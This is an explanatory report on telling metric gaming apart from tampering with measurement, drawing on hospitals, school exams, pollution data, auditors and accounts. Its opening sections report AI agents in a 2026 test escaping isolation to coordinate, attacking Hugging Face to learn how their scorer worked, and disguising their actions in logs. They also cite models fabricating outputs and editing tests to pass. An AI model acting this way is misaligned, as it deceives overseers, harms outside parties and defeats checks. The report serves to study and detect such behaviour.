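In July 2026 OpenAI ran many agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

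Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. To pass, an agent had to submit data that it was supposed to be able to get only by breaking into a target program. The agents soon found a way to produce the data without breaking in, but they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and reject data obtained this way. So they looked for information about how the scorer worked.

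Finding out how a scorer works is a third kind of behaviour, separate from gaming and tampering, because it neither raises a score nor changes the scorer. An agent may use what it learns for gaming, for tampering, or for neither. A programmer, for example, reads the tests to see what the customer wants. Some agents even gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. In one experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article whose file was empty. It read the scoring program, saw that the program checked little more than the format, and then gamed it by making up a summary.

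At Hugging Face, the agents' search for information was part of a larger plan. METR found that they were working together on ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, the agents had disguised actions in the record. These all appeared to be small trials. Falsifying such a record would be input tampering if a score depended on it. OpenAI had never installed the check that the agents feared, so they could have passed with the forged proof they already had, which would also have been input tampering. If they had understood the scorer correctly, they would not have needed most of their plans.

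An overseer can judge this third kind of behaviour by whether the agent was authorised to do it. An agent may read a test file that the developer has left open but may not break into another company's computers, whatever it means to do with what it finds. Thinking about the scorer is harder to prohibit. The Qwen Team found that in 8.8 per cent of runs the agent considered how the grader worked when deciding what to submit. Those runs passed slightly less often than average, so there is no sign that doing so helped.

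### One failure or two?

Some researchers think the line between gaming and tampering matters less than what lies on both sides of it. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), everything starts from the gap between an output's true worth and its score:

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Here x is the situation, y is the model's output, r* is the output's true worth and r̃ is its score. On this view, long-winded answers, flattery, invented reasoning and tampering with the evaluator are "simply different strategies for exploiting" the gap between r* and r̃.

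The Hugging Face incident gives this view some support. The agents worked in parallel on replacing the target program with an easier one, altering the records, and interfering with the grading, and treated these as alternative ways to get the same passing result. Denison and colleagues' experiment also suggests that practice at one kind of exploit can carry over to the other.

Whether the formula covers tampering depends on what r̃ stands for. If it is the number the computer finally prints, the leap-year program with the exception and the one with the edited test both score three out of three, which is more than they deserve. If r̃ is the developer's original set of tests, the program with the edited test still scores two. In that case the agent has replaced r̃ with another rule, and the gain comes from the replacement. Wang and colleagues seem to need the second reading when they classify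 the exploits, because they put rewritten tests and reward tampering in a separate class, in which the model alters the medium through which oversight works.

Metric gaming and interference also respond differently when an overseer protects the tests. Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only and undid any changes before scoring. This worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing the tests. It did not stop agents from writing special cases for the tests, or from submitting answers programmed to count as equal to any value, which interfere with the scoring without changing a protected file.

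## Telling the two apart from the evidence

A health ministry can't rerun its measurement as a software developer can. It usually has only the figure that the hospital sent in, and a good figure tells it very little. Bevan and Hood list four possibilities when an organisation reports that it has met a target:

1. All is well, in the measured work and everywhere else.
2. The measured work has improved at the expense of work that nobody measures.
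3. The figures are good, but staff reached them in ways that defeat the purpose of the target.
4. The organisation missed the target and manipulated the data to hide it.

Manipulating the data is usually tampering, and meeting a target while defeating its purpose is Goodharting. Neglecting unmeasured work is also Goodharting if the overseer's goal covers that work, as a health ministry's goal presumably does.

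The ministry could guess better if it knew what sort of managers it had. Bevan and Hood describe "saints", who report their own failures unprompted, and "honest triers", who don't volunteer their failures but don't manipulate the data. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the ministry's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity, while "rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. If a saint reports success, the ministry can probably believe it. But the ministry can't tell which managers are which, and the target may change the mix, because honest managers see gamers collect the rewards and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

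### A crowd just inside the limit

People who doubt a figure often look at how the individual cases behind it are distributed. In English emergency departments, many more patients left just before the four-hour limit than the general pattern would suggest. This kind of peak is called *bunching*.

Suppose that 120 of the invented hospital's 1,000 patients have recorded stays ending in the last ten minutes before the limit, and only ten have stays ending in the ten minutes after it. All four possibilities could produce these numbers. Doctors may hurry to finish with the patients who have waited longest, as the limit is meant to encourage. They may manage this only by borrowing nurses from the wards, leaving patients there with less care. They may send people to beds they don't need at three hours and 55 minutes. Or a clerk may enter three hours and 58 minutes for patients who stayed for five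 hours.

Bunching at a threshold is unlikely to be chance. It shows that the threshold matters to someone who can influence the recorded time, but whether it is also evidence of interference with the measurement depends on how precisely an honest person could aim for the threshold. A hospital can time a patient's move to within a few minutes, but an ambulance crew can't easily choose to arrive after seven minutes and 50 seconds instead of eight and a half minutes, because that depends on distance and traffic. The spike at eight minutes in some ambulance services' records is therefore much stronger evidence of interference than the hospitals' four-hour peak, which was also less pronounced.

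The patients bunched just under the time limit may not be ones who would otherwise have been late. Bevan and Hood point out that a threshold also gives anyone who would comfortably beat it a reason to let their performance slip towards it. A patient with a sprained wrist who could have gone home after two hours may wait three and a half because the staff are busy with people closer to the limit.

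In China, a day counted as a "blue-sky day" if a city's air pollution index was 100 or lower (Chen, Jin and colleagues, *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*). From 2003, a city needed at least 292 blue-sky days a year, or 80 per cent, to qualify for a national environmental award, and in 2007 the government raised this to 85 per cent. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined the daily figures that cities themselves reported between 2001 and 2010 for PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across. It found a suspicious break at the blue-sky cut-off in about half the cities.

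A city could produce such a break without falsifying its readings, by telling factories to slow down whenever the index was heading for 105. However, Ghanem and Zhang also found that the suspicious reports tended to come on days when an anomaly was hardest to detect. A city that had cleaned its air would have had no reason to prefer those days.

### Measuring again and measuring something else

To get further, the overseer needs information that the measured party didn't supply, and two tests provide different kinds. Auditors and researchers already use both tests, but pairing them to distinguish gaming from tampering is this report's own proposal.

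The first test is a *repeat measurement*, in which an independent party applies the same definition to the same cases. For example, an auditor could use ward records, ambulance logs or a door camera to check whether patients really left on time when the hospital recorded that they did. This test detects false records but not gaming, because the records are true when a metric is gamed.

The other test is a *second measure*, a different indicator of the same goal with no reward attached. A ministry that wants prompt, good care might count how many patients return within a week with the same complaint. This test reveals a gap between the metric and the goal, whatever caused it. Needless admissions and forged departure times both create such a gap, since neither makes patients better.

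| Repeat measurement | Second measure | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the record | Improves | Real improvement |
| Agrees with the record | Does not improve | Goodharting |
| Disagrees with the record | Does not improve | False records, perhaps with gaming as well |
| Disagrees with the record | Improves | Real improvement, with careless or dishonest records |

Finding an error in a record doesn't show why the record is wrong. Bevan and Hood report that auditors of 41 NHS trusts found errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting at three. The direction of the errors is a clue to intent, because careless mistakes should hurt the score about as often as they help it. But a pattern of helpful errors doesn't prove intent, since convenient habits can persist without anyone planning them.

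English emergency departments may belong in the last row. Patient surveys, a rough repeat of the official measurement, consistently gave lower figures. In 2002–03 most trusts reported that at least 90 per cent of patients met the four-hour limit, while 69 per cent of patients said they had. Two years later 77 per cent said so, still well below the official figure. If patients' answers are off by the same amount every year, the rise of eight percentage points suggests that waits did get shorter, even though the official figures overstated performance. The National Audit Office also found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied.

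A second measure has to suit the goal. Another study that Bevan and Hood cited found no relation between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult intensive care. This counts against the stars as a summary of the whole organisation, which is how the government published them. It doesn't show that the waiting-time targets had failed, because those targets weren't meant to improve intensive care.

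### What passes both tests

If officials spray water around an air monitor, a repeat reading at the same site will not reveal it, because a second sampler would draw in the same damp air. A reading taken a few streets away could reveal it.

An institution can pass both tests while neglecting work that the target doesn't cover. If a hospital cancels eye patients' follow-up appointments to meet a target for new ones, an auditor will find that the new appointments took place, and the new patients' sight may well have benefited. To detect the neglect, the overseer would have to measure follow-ups too, which requires guessing in advance what the hospital would neglect.

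Repeating the measurement never detects scoring-rule tampering, because the auditor applies the altered definition. The second measure should detect it, unless it uses the altered definition too. For example, after the hospital got psychiatric patients exempted, 900 of the remaining 947 patients met the four-hour limit. The ministry then decides to ask patients whether their care was prompt, but the hospital draws up the mailing list from patients who count towards the target. If those who left within four hours say yes and the rest say no, the survey gives 95 per cent, the same as the official figure. A survey of all 1,000 patients would have given 90 per cent.

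An overseer can guard against this by choosing the second measure before the definition changes, or by drawing the sample from a list the hospital doesn't control. The source of the list also matters when repeating the measurement. Police inspectors in England and Wales could find the missing crimes only by starting from the public's reports.

### How many records to check

Suppose the hospital reports that 950 of its 1,000 patients met the limit, and 50 of those 950 successes are false. An auditor checks *n* of the 950, chosen at random, and can always establish the real time. The chance of missing every false record is

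(900/950) × (899/949) × (898/948) × …, with *n* factors.

If the auditor checks 20 records, the probability of finding nothing wrong is 0.34, or about one in three. It falls to just below 5 per cent for 54 records and about five in a million for 200.

An auditor needs a smaller sample to detect false records than to estimate how many there are. A check of 200 would typically turn up ten or eleven false records. The auditor could then estimate that about 50 of the 950 were false, but the margin of error would run from roughly 25 to 75, so the hospital's real performance could be anywhere between about 87 and 93 per cent.

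Bunching shows the auditor where to look. If all 50 false records are among the 120 that fall in the last ten minutes before the limit, a check of 20 of those 120 would miss them all about five or six times in a million. That is about as good as checking 200 records from the full list. But a clerk who expects this check can type 3 hours 10 instead of 3 hours 58, and the auditor then needs the larger sample again.

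The calculation also assumes that somebody can still find out when each patient left. In a real hospital, the only other record may be a note by the same nurse who entered the departure time. Schools are easier to check, because the pupils can take another test.

### Altered answers in Chicago

From 1996, a Chicago public school could be put on probation if too few of its pupils did well on a multiple-choice exam, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Ultimately, the city could close the school and dismiss or reassign its staff. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt searched the results from 1993 to 2000 for signs that teachers or administrators had cheated. They had every pupil's answer to every question, for more than 40,000 classes.

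They looked for two signs. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a poor year, because a pupil whose teacher corrected her answers knows no more than before and falls back when the next teacher doesn't. They ranked each class's gain from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) and calculated

score swing = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A class whose gains rank at 0.98 one year and 0.05 the next scores 0.96 + 0.90 = 1.86. A class that gains as much the first year but ranks average the next scores 0.96 + 0.25 = 1.21.

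The other sign was a strange pattern in the answers. For example, half a class might give the same answers to the same six questions in a row, or pupils might get the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong.

Strange answers and large score swings can each occur by chance, so Jacob and Levitt relied on how often the two occurred together. In most classes they were almost unrelated, but large swings were much more common among the classes with the very strangest answers. In an invented example, if the usual relation predicts large swings in three of the 50 strangest classes and 14 have them, the estimate is that the extra 11 cheated. From the real data, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year.

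They tested several innocent explanations. When they shuffled pupils into imaginary classes and ran the same analysis, the signs of cheating disappeared, so the method does not create those signs by itself. The questions with the most similar answers were no more likely to test a single skill in suspicious classes than in others, which suggests that the similarity did not come from a teacher spending months on one topic, such as fractions. They also altered real answer sheets to imitate an excellent teacher who helped half the class answer six more questions correctly, mostly easy ones. The method wrongly labelled that teacher a cheat 2 per cent of the time.

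In many classes, nearly every pupil's answers ended in a long run of the same letter. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so filling in the blanks could only help. This was gaming if the pupils did it because their teacher had told them to, and tampering if the teacher did it after they had gone home. The answer sheets would look the same either way, and Jacob and Levitt left these cases out of their count.

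### The retest

In spring 2002 the head of the school system let the two economists choose classes for a retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results. Three or four weeks after the ordinary exam, specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets closely. The economists had identified 76 of these classes beforehand as suspected of cheating, four of them because of anonymous tips. The other 41 were for comparison. The table shows the reading results in points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

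| Classes | Gain over the year | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange answers, large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Strange answers, ordinary gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Ordinary answers, large gains | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The most suspicious classes had seemed to make about two years' progress in one. On the retest they looked average.

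The comparison classes make this convincing. Staff told pupils that the retest would not affect them, so scores in the suspected classes could have fallen from lack of effort, but the randomly chosen classes were told the same thing and lost only 2.3 points. Luck could also explain the drop, since a class picked for a large gain is likely to have had some luck on the first test. But the classes with ordinary answers were also picked for large gains, and they kept their gains on the retest.

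The mathematics results were less clear, partly because a class under suspicion for one of the three mathematics papers had to resit all of them. The most suspicious classes lost 10.7 points but still finished above average, and the classes with large gains and ordinary answers lost 3.3 points. Based on the retests, the city opened investigations into 29 classes.

The retest shows that the first scores did not reflect what pupils could do unaided, but not whether someone had corrected the sheets, whispered answers or taught the questions in advance. All three are tampering, so which one occurred matters more for discipline than for the classification.

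The paper calls the teachers whose classes kept their gains "good teachers". They may well be, but a retest with another version of the same exam can't distinguish good teaching from months of drilling for that type of exam. Telling them apart requires a second measure, usually a test that nobody has a reason to prepare for.

Suppose a district's pupils gain 12 points on the exam that decides their schools' future and 4 points on another test of the same skills that has no consequences. Eight points of the gain did not carry over to the second test. Jacob and Levitt cite two studies, one by Jacob alone and one by Klein and colleagues, as finding that much of the gain on high-stakes tests did not carry over to other tests. Pupils may not try as hard when a test doesn't count, and the two tests may cover somewhat different topics. But comparing gains instead of scores largely cancels out these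 differences unless they change from year to year.

When scores rise more on a high-stakes test than on a low-stakes one, the cause could be drilling or altered answer sheets, because neither raises scores on the other test. If the gains hold up on a secure retest, altered answer sheets are an unlikely explanation and drilling is a more likely one.

### Generous marking in New York

In New York, high-school students had to pass the Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. The pass mark was 55 or 65 out of 100, depending on the diploma and the year a student started. Until 2012, teachers marked the exams at the students' own schools. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1.6 million of these exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010.

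They counted how many papers received each score, fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the cut-offs, and extended it across the scores near them. In a simplified example with invented numbers and a cut-off of 65, the curve predicts 1,000 papers at every score from 60 to 65. The actual counts are 560 at each score from 60 to 64 and 3,200 at 65. That is 2,200 fewer papers than predicted below the cut-off and 2,200 more at it, so teachers seem to have raised 44 per cent of the 5,000 papers that should just have failed. The estimate from the real data was also 44 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all the exams.

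Bunching alone would not establish that markers had changed scores. Students might have aimed for exactly 65, but only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into the final score. Students who failed might have kept retaking the exam until they passed, but Dee and colleagues counted first attempts only. Schools might have given extra lessons to students near the cut-off, which would have been gaming or even good teaching.

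In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that had just failed, and the cluster of scores at the pass mark shrank by about 80 per cent. In 2012 teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites, and the cluster disappeared. Neither reform changed how students were taught, so the cluster must have come from the marking and not from extra lessons.

The re-marking was itself a repeat measurement. The rules required different teachers to re-mark the open questions on mathematics and science papers that scored between 60 and 64, to make sure the score was accurate. But these teachers worked at the same school, and they re-marked only papers that had failed. A paper wrongly given 66 was never re-marked, so even an honest second marker could only increase the number of passes.

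Few of the individual decisions would have looked wrong. In English, one more point on an essay could lift a final score from 63 to 67, and a sympathetic grader can usually find a reason to give one. As with the borderline assaults, the overall pattern is plainly biased, but nobody can say which papers the teachers inflated. Pressure on schools to improve their results didn't explain the pattern, and Dee and colleagues think teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of failing.

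The Regents exams also show how a second measure can mislead when it depends on the first. Graduation rates, an obvious choice, would have been a poor check on exam scores, because a student who needs a 65 to graduate becomes more likely to graduate when a teacher turns a 63 into a 67. The study estimates that an inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, so the two measures would have appeared to confirm each other. A better second measure would have been whether students took the exams needed for the advanced diploma. An inflated score lowered the chance of that by about ten percentage points, apparently because some students moved on without having learned the basics.

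### When China automated its monitors

An overseer who doubts an old pollution reading can't measure that day's air again, so they have to look for a change in who or what takes the readings. China made such a change when it replaced the cities' own reporting with automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* uses this switch much as the Regents study uses the change of markers.

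*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* makes 654 comparisons of reported PM10 shortly before and shortly after automatic monitoring began, on a date that varied from city to city. Reported pollution rose by 35 per cent immediately, and the increase lasted.

Pollution changes with the weather, the season and the economy, but none of these would be expected to make it jump on the day a city switches its equipment. Because cities switched on different days, a single national event can't explain the jumps either. The increase lasted, so early faults in the new machines are also an unlikely explanation. If the new readings were right and the air had not changed, a true level of 135 would previously have appeared as 100, so the old figures left out about a quarter of the pollution.

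A difference between the instruments could also produce a sudden and lasting jump, for example if the new equipment caught particles that the old methods lost. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude this by itself. The break that Ghanem and Zhang found at the blue-sky cut-off helps, because an instrument that reads too low should do so at every level of pollution and shouldn't produce extra days just below 100. The two findings together make a much better case for false reporting than either does alone.

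After the switch, people also searched online more often for face masks and air filters. This suggests that the old figures had led them to protect themselves too little. But people were probably reacting to the published readings, so the searches don't independently measure air quality.

Automation made false reporting harder, but it could not show whether the air at the station was typical of the city's air. To check this, an overseer needs measurements from elsewhere, such as satellite estimates.

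### Once people know the test

A detection test is also a measurement, and people can learn to pass it. Bevan and Hood give the extreme example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method that compares doctors' death rates would have flagged him by 1988 if someone had applied it to the records of the time. But Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known the threshold, he would probably have stayed below it, while the method would have flagged innocent doctors with unusually frail patients.

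The Chicago method has the same weakness. Jacob and Levitt tested it by tampering with answer sheets themselves. When they corrected six consecutive answers for half a class, the method detected the tampering a little under 60 per cent of the time. When they scattered the six corrections, the rate fell to 34 per cent. When they corrected only three answers for a quarter of the class, it was 4 per cent for consecutive answers and 2 per cent for scattered ones. A teacher who reads the article can learn from it that a few scattered corrections are the hardest to detect.

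A secure retest is much harder to prepare for, because the pupils have to answer the new questions themselves, however well the teacher hid her corrections to their earlier answers.

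## Whether the two failures need different remedies

A secure retest can show that someone altered last year's answer sheets, but the overseer still has to decide what to change before next year's exam. A broader exam might help if the problem was drilling, but its answer sheets would be just as easy to alter. To prevent tampering, the school needs a locked cupboard for the sheets and outside markers.

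Leike and colleagues make the same division for AI agents, proposing better scoring to address gaming and better protection against tampering. They think better scoring can solve gaming in principle, but say that whether it will in practice is an open question and possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They suggest, among other things, collecting feedback throughout training. In the Atari experiment, the experimenters had frozen the scoring model, so nobody could lower the score for overrated play once the agent had found and exploited it.

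One AI safety newsletter writer, commenting on Armstrong's post about the domes, doubted that any remedy would solve all of wireheading without also solving gaming in general. On this view, wireheading has no distinguishing feature that a remedy could target. The writer accepted that narrower failures, such as reward tampering, do have clear features and may have their own remedies.

The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Leike and colleagues were writing about the narrower failures. Their division seems right in the clearest cases. If the invented hospital installed a clock at its exit that scanned patients' wristbands, nobody could type in an earlier departure time, but the managers could still admit people who did not need a bed. Counting needless admissions against the hospital would lead the managers to make fewer of them, but would not stop the clerk from typing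 in any time she liked. It is still disputed whether an overseer can apply one remedy without the other, and whether the borderline cases need their own remedy.

### Making a metric harder to game

Manheim discusses several ways to make gaming less worthwhile, and each has a cost.

*Diversification* means using several metrics instead of one. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and sport count for nothing, and even a crude measure of them would reduce the pressure to drop them. Several metrics are also harder to game at once, because they tend to require different behaviour. But a complicated score motivates people less, and its designers find it harder to foresee how someone will game it. The overseer can also lose an independent measure. If a ministry starts rewarding hospitals for having few patients return within a week, the return rate becomes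 another target.

*Secrecy* works when people understand the goal but do not know how the overseer will measure it. It tends to become less effective over time, since people can work out the metric from who gets rewarded. Officials who know the metric may also leak it if high scores make them look good. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy suits a metric that the overseer uses once and then replaces, as examiners do with their questions.

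*Post-hoc specification* means deciding part of the metric after the work is done, for example by discarding a measure that people have obviously gamed. The threat of this may be enough to discourage gaming. But an official who picks the weights after seeing the results can also favour a friend, so an honest revision should be made before anyone knows whom it will help.

Randomisation can remove that objection. The overseer announces in advance that a lottery will set the weights at the end of the year, so nobody knows them beforehand or chooses them afterwards.

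Suppose a ministry offers a hospital £90,000 for meeting its waiting-time target. The hospital could meet it with needless admissions, which would cost £40,000, or with extra doctors, which would cost £60,000, so gaming leaves it £50,000 better off and honest improvement only £30,000. Now suppose the ministry sets targets for waiting times, return visits and patients' pain, and draws one by lot each December to decide the payment. Needless admissions help with only one target, so they bring in £30,000 on average, and the hospital can expect to lose £10,000. If the extra doctors meet all three targets, they still leave it £30,000 better off.

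The lottery favours honest work only if honest work improves every measure, and it does little to stop a clerk with access to the records from falsifying them. If she can falsify each of the three figures for £5,000, a hospital that had been gaming its waiting times might well turn to her, because falsifying all three would cost £15,000 and secure the full £90,000.

Randomising when to measure is more widely useful. If the Environmental Protection Agency had drawn its monitoring days at random and kept them secret, American counties that cleaned their air one day in six could not have timed this to the monitoring, and their readings would on average have matched their true pollution levels. An unannounced test on the road would have caught Volkswagen's cars with their pollution controls turned down. The same remedy therefore works on both the counties' gaming and Volkswagen's tampering. This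 supports the newsletter writer's doubt, at least for failures that depend on knowing when or where the measurement will happen.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The usual remedies for tampering are to have someone independent take the measurements, to keep the people who gain from a score away from producing it, and to re-check a random sample. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried all three together in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

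In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

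The economists and the state's pollution regulator changed the audit system at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. At these factories, the regulator's scheme assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

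Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, and 73 per cent fell in a narrow band just below it. When engineers measured the same chimneys, 59 per cent were over the limit and 19 per cent were in the band. The engineers also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to protect dirty factories would have had no reason to make clean ones look worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest that inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

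Across all pollutants, audits under the old system showed factories within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the engineers' readings did. Under the new system the gap was about five points. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39 per cent of factories in the band just below the particle limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' readings.

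Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. Factories could have gamed the audits instead by running their filters only for the visits, which auditors scheduled in advance. But the economists measured pollution about six months after the last audit, so the fall was probably not confined to audit days.

The changes were introduced together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor whose work was not re-checked could take the higher fee and a bribe as well. If auditors were re-checked but not randomly assigned, those known for leniency would still win customers. An auditor assigned at random to a factory that paid too little would still have to skip readings. An overseer who copied only the cheapest change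 might therefore get much less than a proportionate share of the benefit.

### Nurses in Udaipur

Independent measurement failed in another Indian experiment, in Rajasthan's Udaipur district. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) describes a scheme to get government nurses to come to work, which raised attendance at first but had no effect by the end.

An earlier survey had found the district's village health centres closed 56 per cent of the time. In 2006 a local charity, Seva Mandir, gave nurses at randomly chosen centres a password-protected machine that stamped the date and time. On monitored days each nurse had to stamp and sign a register three times. A nurse absent for more than half of her monitored days in a month would lose pay for the absences, and would face suspension if it happened in a second month.

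The economists also sent people to the centres without warning to see who was there. Where a centre had only one nurse, the scheme monitored that nurse on Mondays. Between May and October 2006, the visitors found these nurses present 59 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent at similar centres outside the scheme. From November to the following June, the figure was 43 per cent for both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were present less often than the others.

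Almost none of this decline appeared as absence in the official records. Instead, the number of "exempt days", when a nurse had permission to be elsewhere, rose, as did the number of days with "machine problems". Some of the machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall, which nurses had told Seva Mandir they would do. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until she got a working one. She could get one only if she was at the centre when the charity's monitor visited, so she stayed away.

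The exempt days depended on officials at the local health centres, who decided which absences to excuse and also paid the nurses' wages. The number of official meetings had not risen, but the nurses were reporting more surveys and immunisation work in the villages, which nobody could check. The officials refused to share their lists of exemptions. Either they were excusing nurses who they knew were at home, or the nurses were inventing excuses and the officials were accepting them. Banerjee and colleagues regard the two as much the same.

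The head of the district had wanted the scheme, but the local health officials had to listen to the nurses' complaints. Abolishing the scheme would have been embarrassing, since it required nurses to turn up only half the time. It was easier to keep the rules and excuse the absences, which also gave the district head no grounds for disciplining anyone.

Of the steps from an event to a score, Seva Mandir had protected the sensing but left the classifying and scoring to people who wanted the scheme to fail. Separating duties matters when someone who handles one of these steps gains from a false figure, and it helps only if the step goes to someone who does not. In the charity's own schools, absences fell by half without such separation. Seva Mandir both monitored teachers' attendance and set their pay by it, but as their employer it wanted them in class.

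The reform in Gujarat worked even though the regulator kept its discretion over which factories to punish. *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from the economists' research centre, J-PAL, therefore goes too far when it concludes that such schemes quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over applying them.

Better protection for the records would not have fully fixed the nurses' scheme. Even while attendance was high, the number of patients did not rise. An open centre had, on average, fewer than one patient at any given time. Villagers may have given up on the public service or not wanted the care it offered. Attendance was therefore a weak metric for health care, however well the clocks were protected. The scheme needed both of the remedies that Leike and colleagues describe.

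### Fifty extra cases

When an overseer blocks one way of raising a score, the measured party may simply use another more. Suppose the manager of the invented hospital again has to turn 900 timely patients into 950. He can game some of the 50 cases by making needless admissions and falsify the rest. Gaming *x* cases costs him *x*², because the first few patients go into empty beds, while later ones displace people who are ill and anger the ward doctors. Each falsified case carries an expected penalty of 40, for example a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 400. His total cost is

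*x*² + 40 × (50 − *x*).

He should game cases as long as the next one costs less than falsifying it. The 20th gamed case adds 20² − 19² = 39, just under the 40 it costs to falsify a case, and the 21st adds 41. So he games 20 and falsifies 30, at a total cost of 1,600.

If the ministry doubles the number of checks, the expected penalty rises to 80, and his best mix becomes 40 gamed and 10 falsified. At a penalty of 100 he games all 50, and further checks don't change his behavior.

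The hospital reports 95 per cent every time. False records fall from 30 to 10 to none, but needless admissions rise from 20 to 50, so the sick people who need those beds are worse off than when the clerk was inventing departure times. An auditor who counted only false records might call the policy a success. The accurate records do at least let the ministry see where the patients went.

Suppose the manager can also treat people faster, at a cost of 60 per patient, and the ministry can double the cost of gaming, perhaps by having outside doctors review admissions. His cheapest mix then depends on which remedies the ministry uses.

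| Remedies | Gamed | Falsified | Treated faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (penalty of 40) | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| More checks on records (penalty of 80) | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Review of admissions (gaming costs 2*x*²) | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Both | 15 | 0 | 35 |

Reviewing admissions alone increases falsification and gets nobody treated faster. Checking the records alone gets 20 patients treated faster but increases gaming. Doing both gets 35 treated faster, more than the sum of their separate effects. These figures are invented, and others would give different mixes, but the reason both checks can be needed is general. A measured party improves its work only when improving is easier than both gaming and tampering. That may be what happened in Gujarat, where the new system made false reports harder to buy and the dirtiest factories seem to have had few easy ways of gaming the audits.

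The ministry could also lower the stakes. If meeting the target were worth only 1,500 to the manager, even the cheapest mix would cost him more than that, at 1,600, so he would honestly report 90 per cent. Manheim similarly suggests attaching a limited incentive to a metric, or using it only as a minimum standard. This works against both gaming and tampering, so the ministry does not need to know which it is facing. But it also weakens the manager's reason to improve. With both of the other remedies in place, the mix that includes 35 faster treatments would cost him 2,550, which is more than the 1,500 he would earn.

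A minimum standard can also become a target. Manheim's example is a legal limit on how long airline crews may work. Once airlines had to measure hours, they had a reason to schedule crews right up to the limit, so some crews may now be more tired than before.

### After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Companies' accounts offer some evidence that this kind of substitution happens. A manager who wants a higher profit this year can change the accounting, for example by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay their bills (*accrual-based* earnings management), or change the business, for example by postponing research or repairs (*real* earnings management). According to a university research summary (HKUST, 2013), 80 per cent of finance chiefs in one survey had cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to reach a profit figure.

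Real earnings management is Goodharting, because the accounts correctly record a spending cut made to improve reported earnings. Accrual-based management is closer to input tampering, because it changes how the same business appears in the accounts. The match is imperfect, since accounting rules allow many of these choices.

In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. If managers substitute one method for the other, stricter policing of the accounts should reduce accrual-based management and increase real management. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2004) found this pattern. Accrual-based management rose steadily from 1987 until the act, then dropped significantly.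 Real management had been declining before the act and rose significantly after it.

The timing fits the model, but the act applied to American public companies all at once, so its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed in 2002. The scandals may have made managers and auditors more careful with accounting estimates. In the version published in 2008, Cohen and colleagues also report that the rise in accrual-based management before the act coincided with a rise in pay linked to the share price. A change in managers' pay could explain part of the pattern.

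*Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management* (Zang, 2012) tested the trade-off more directly by comparing the drawbacks of each method for a company. Managers relied more on the method with relatively small drawbacks for them. The order of events also helps test the trade-off, because a company has to cut its research budget during the year but can still adjust its accounting estimates after the year has ended.

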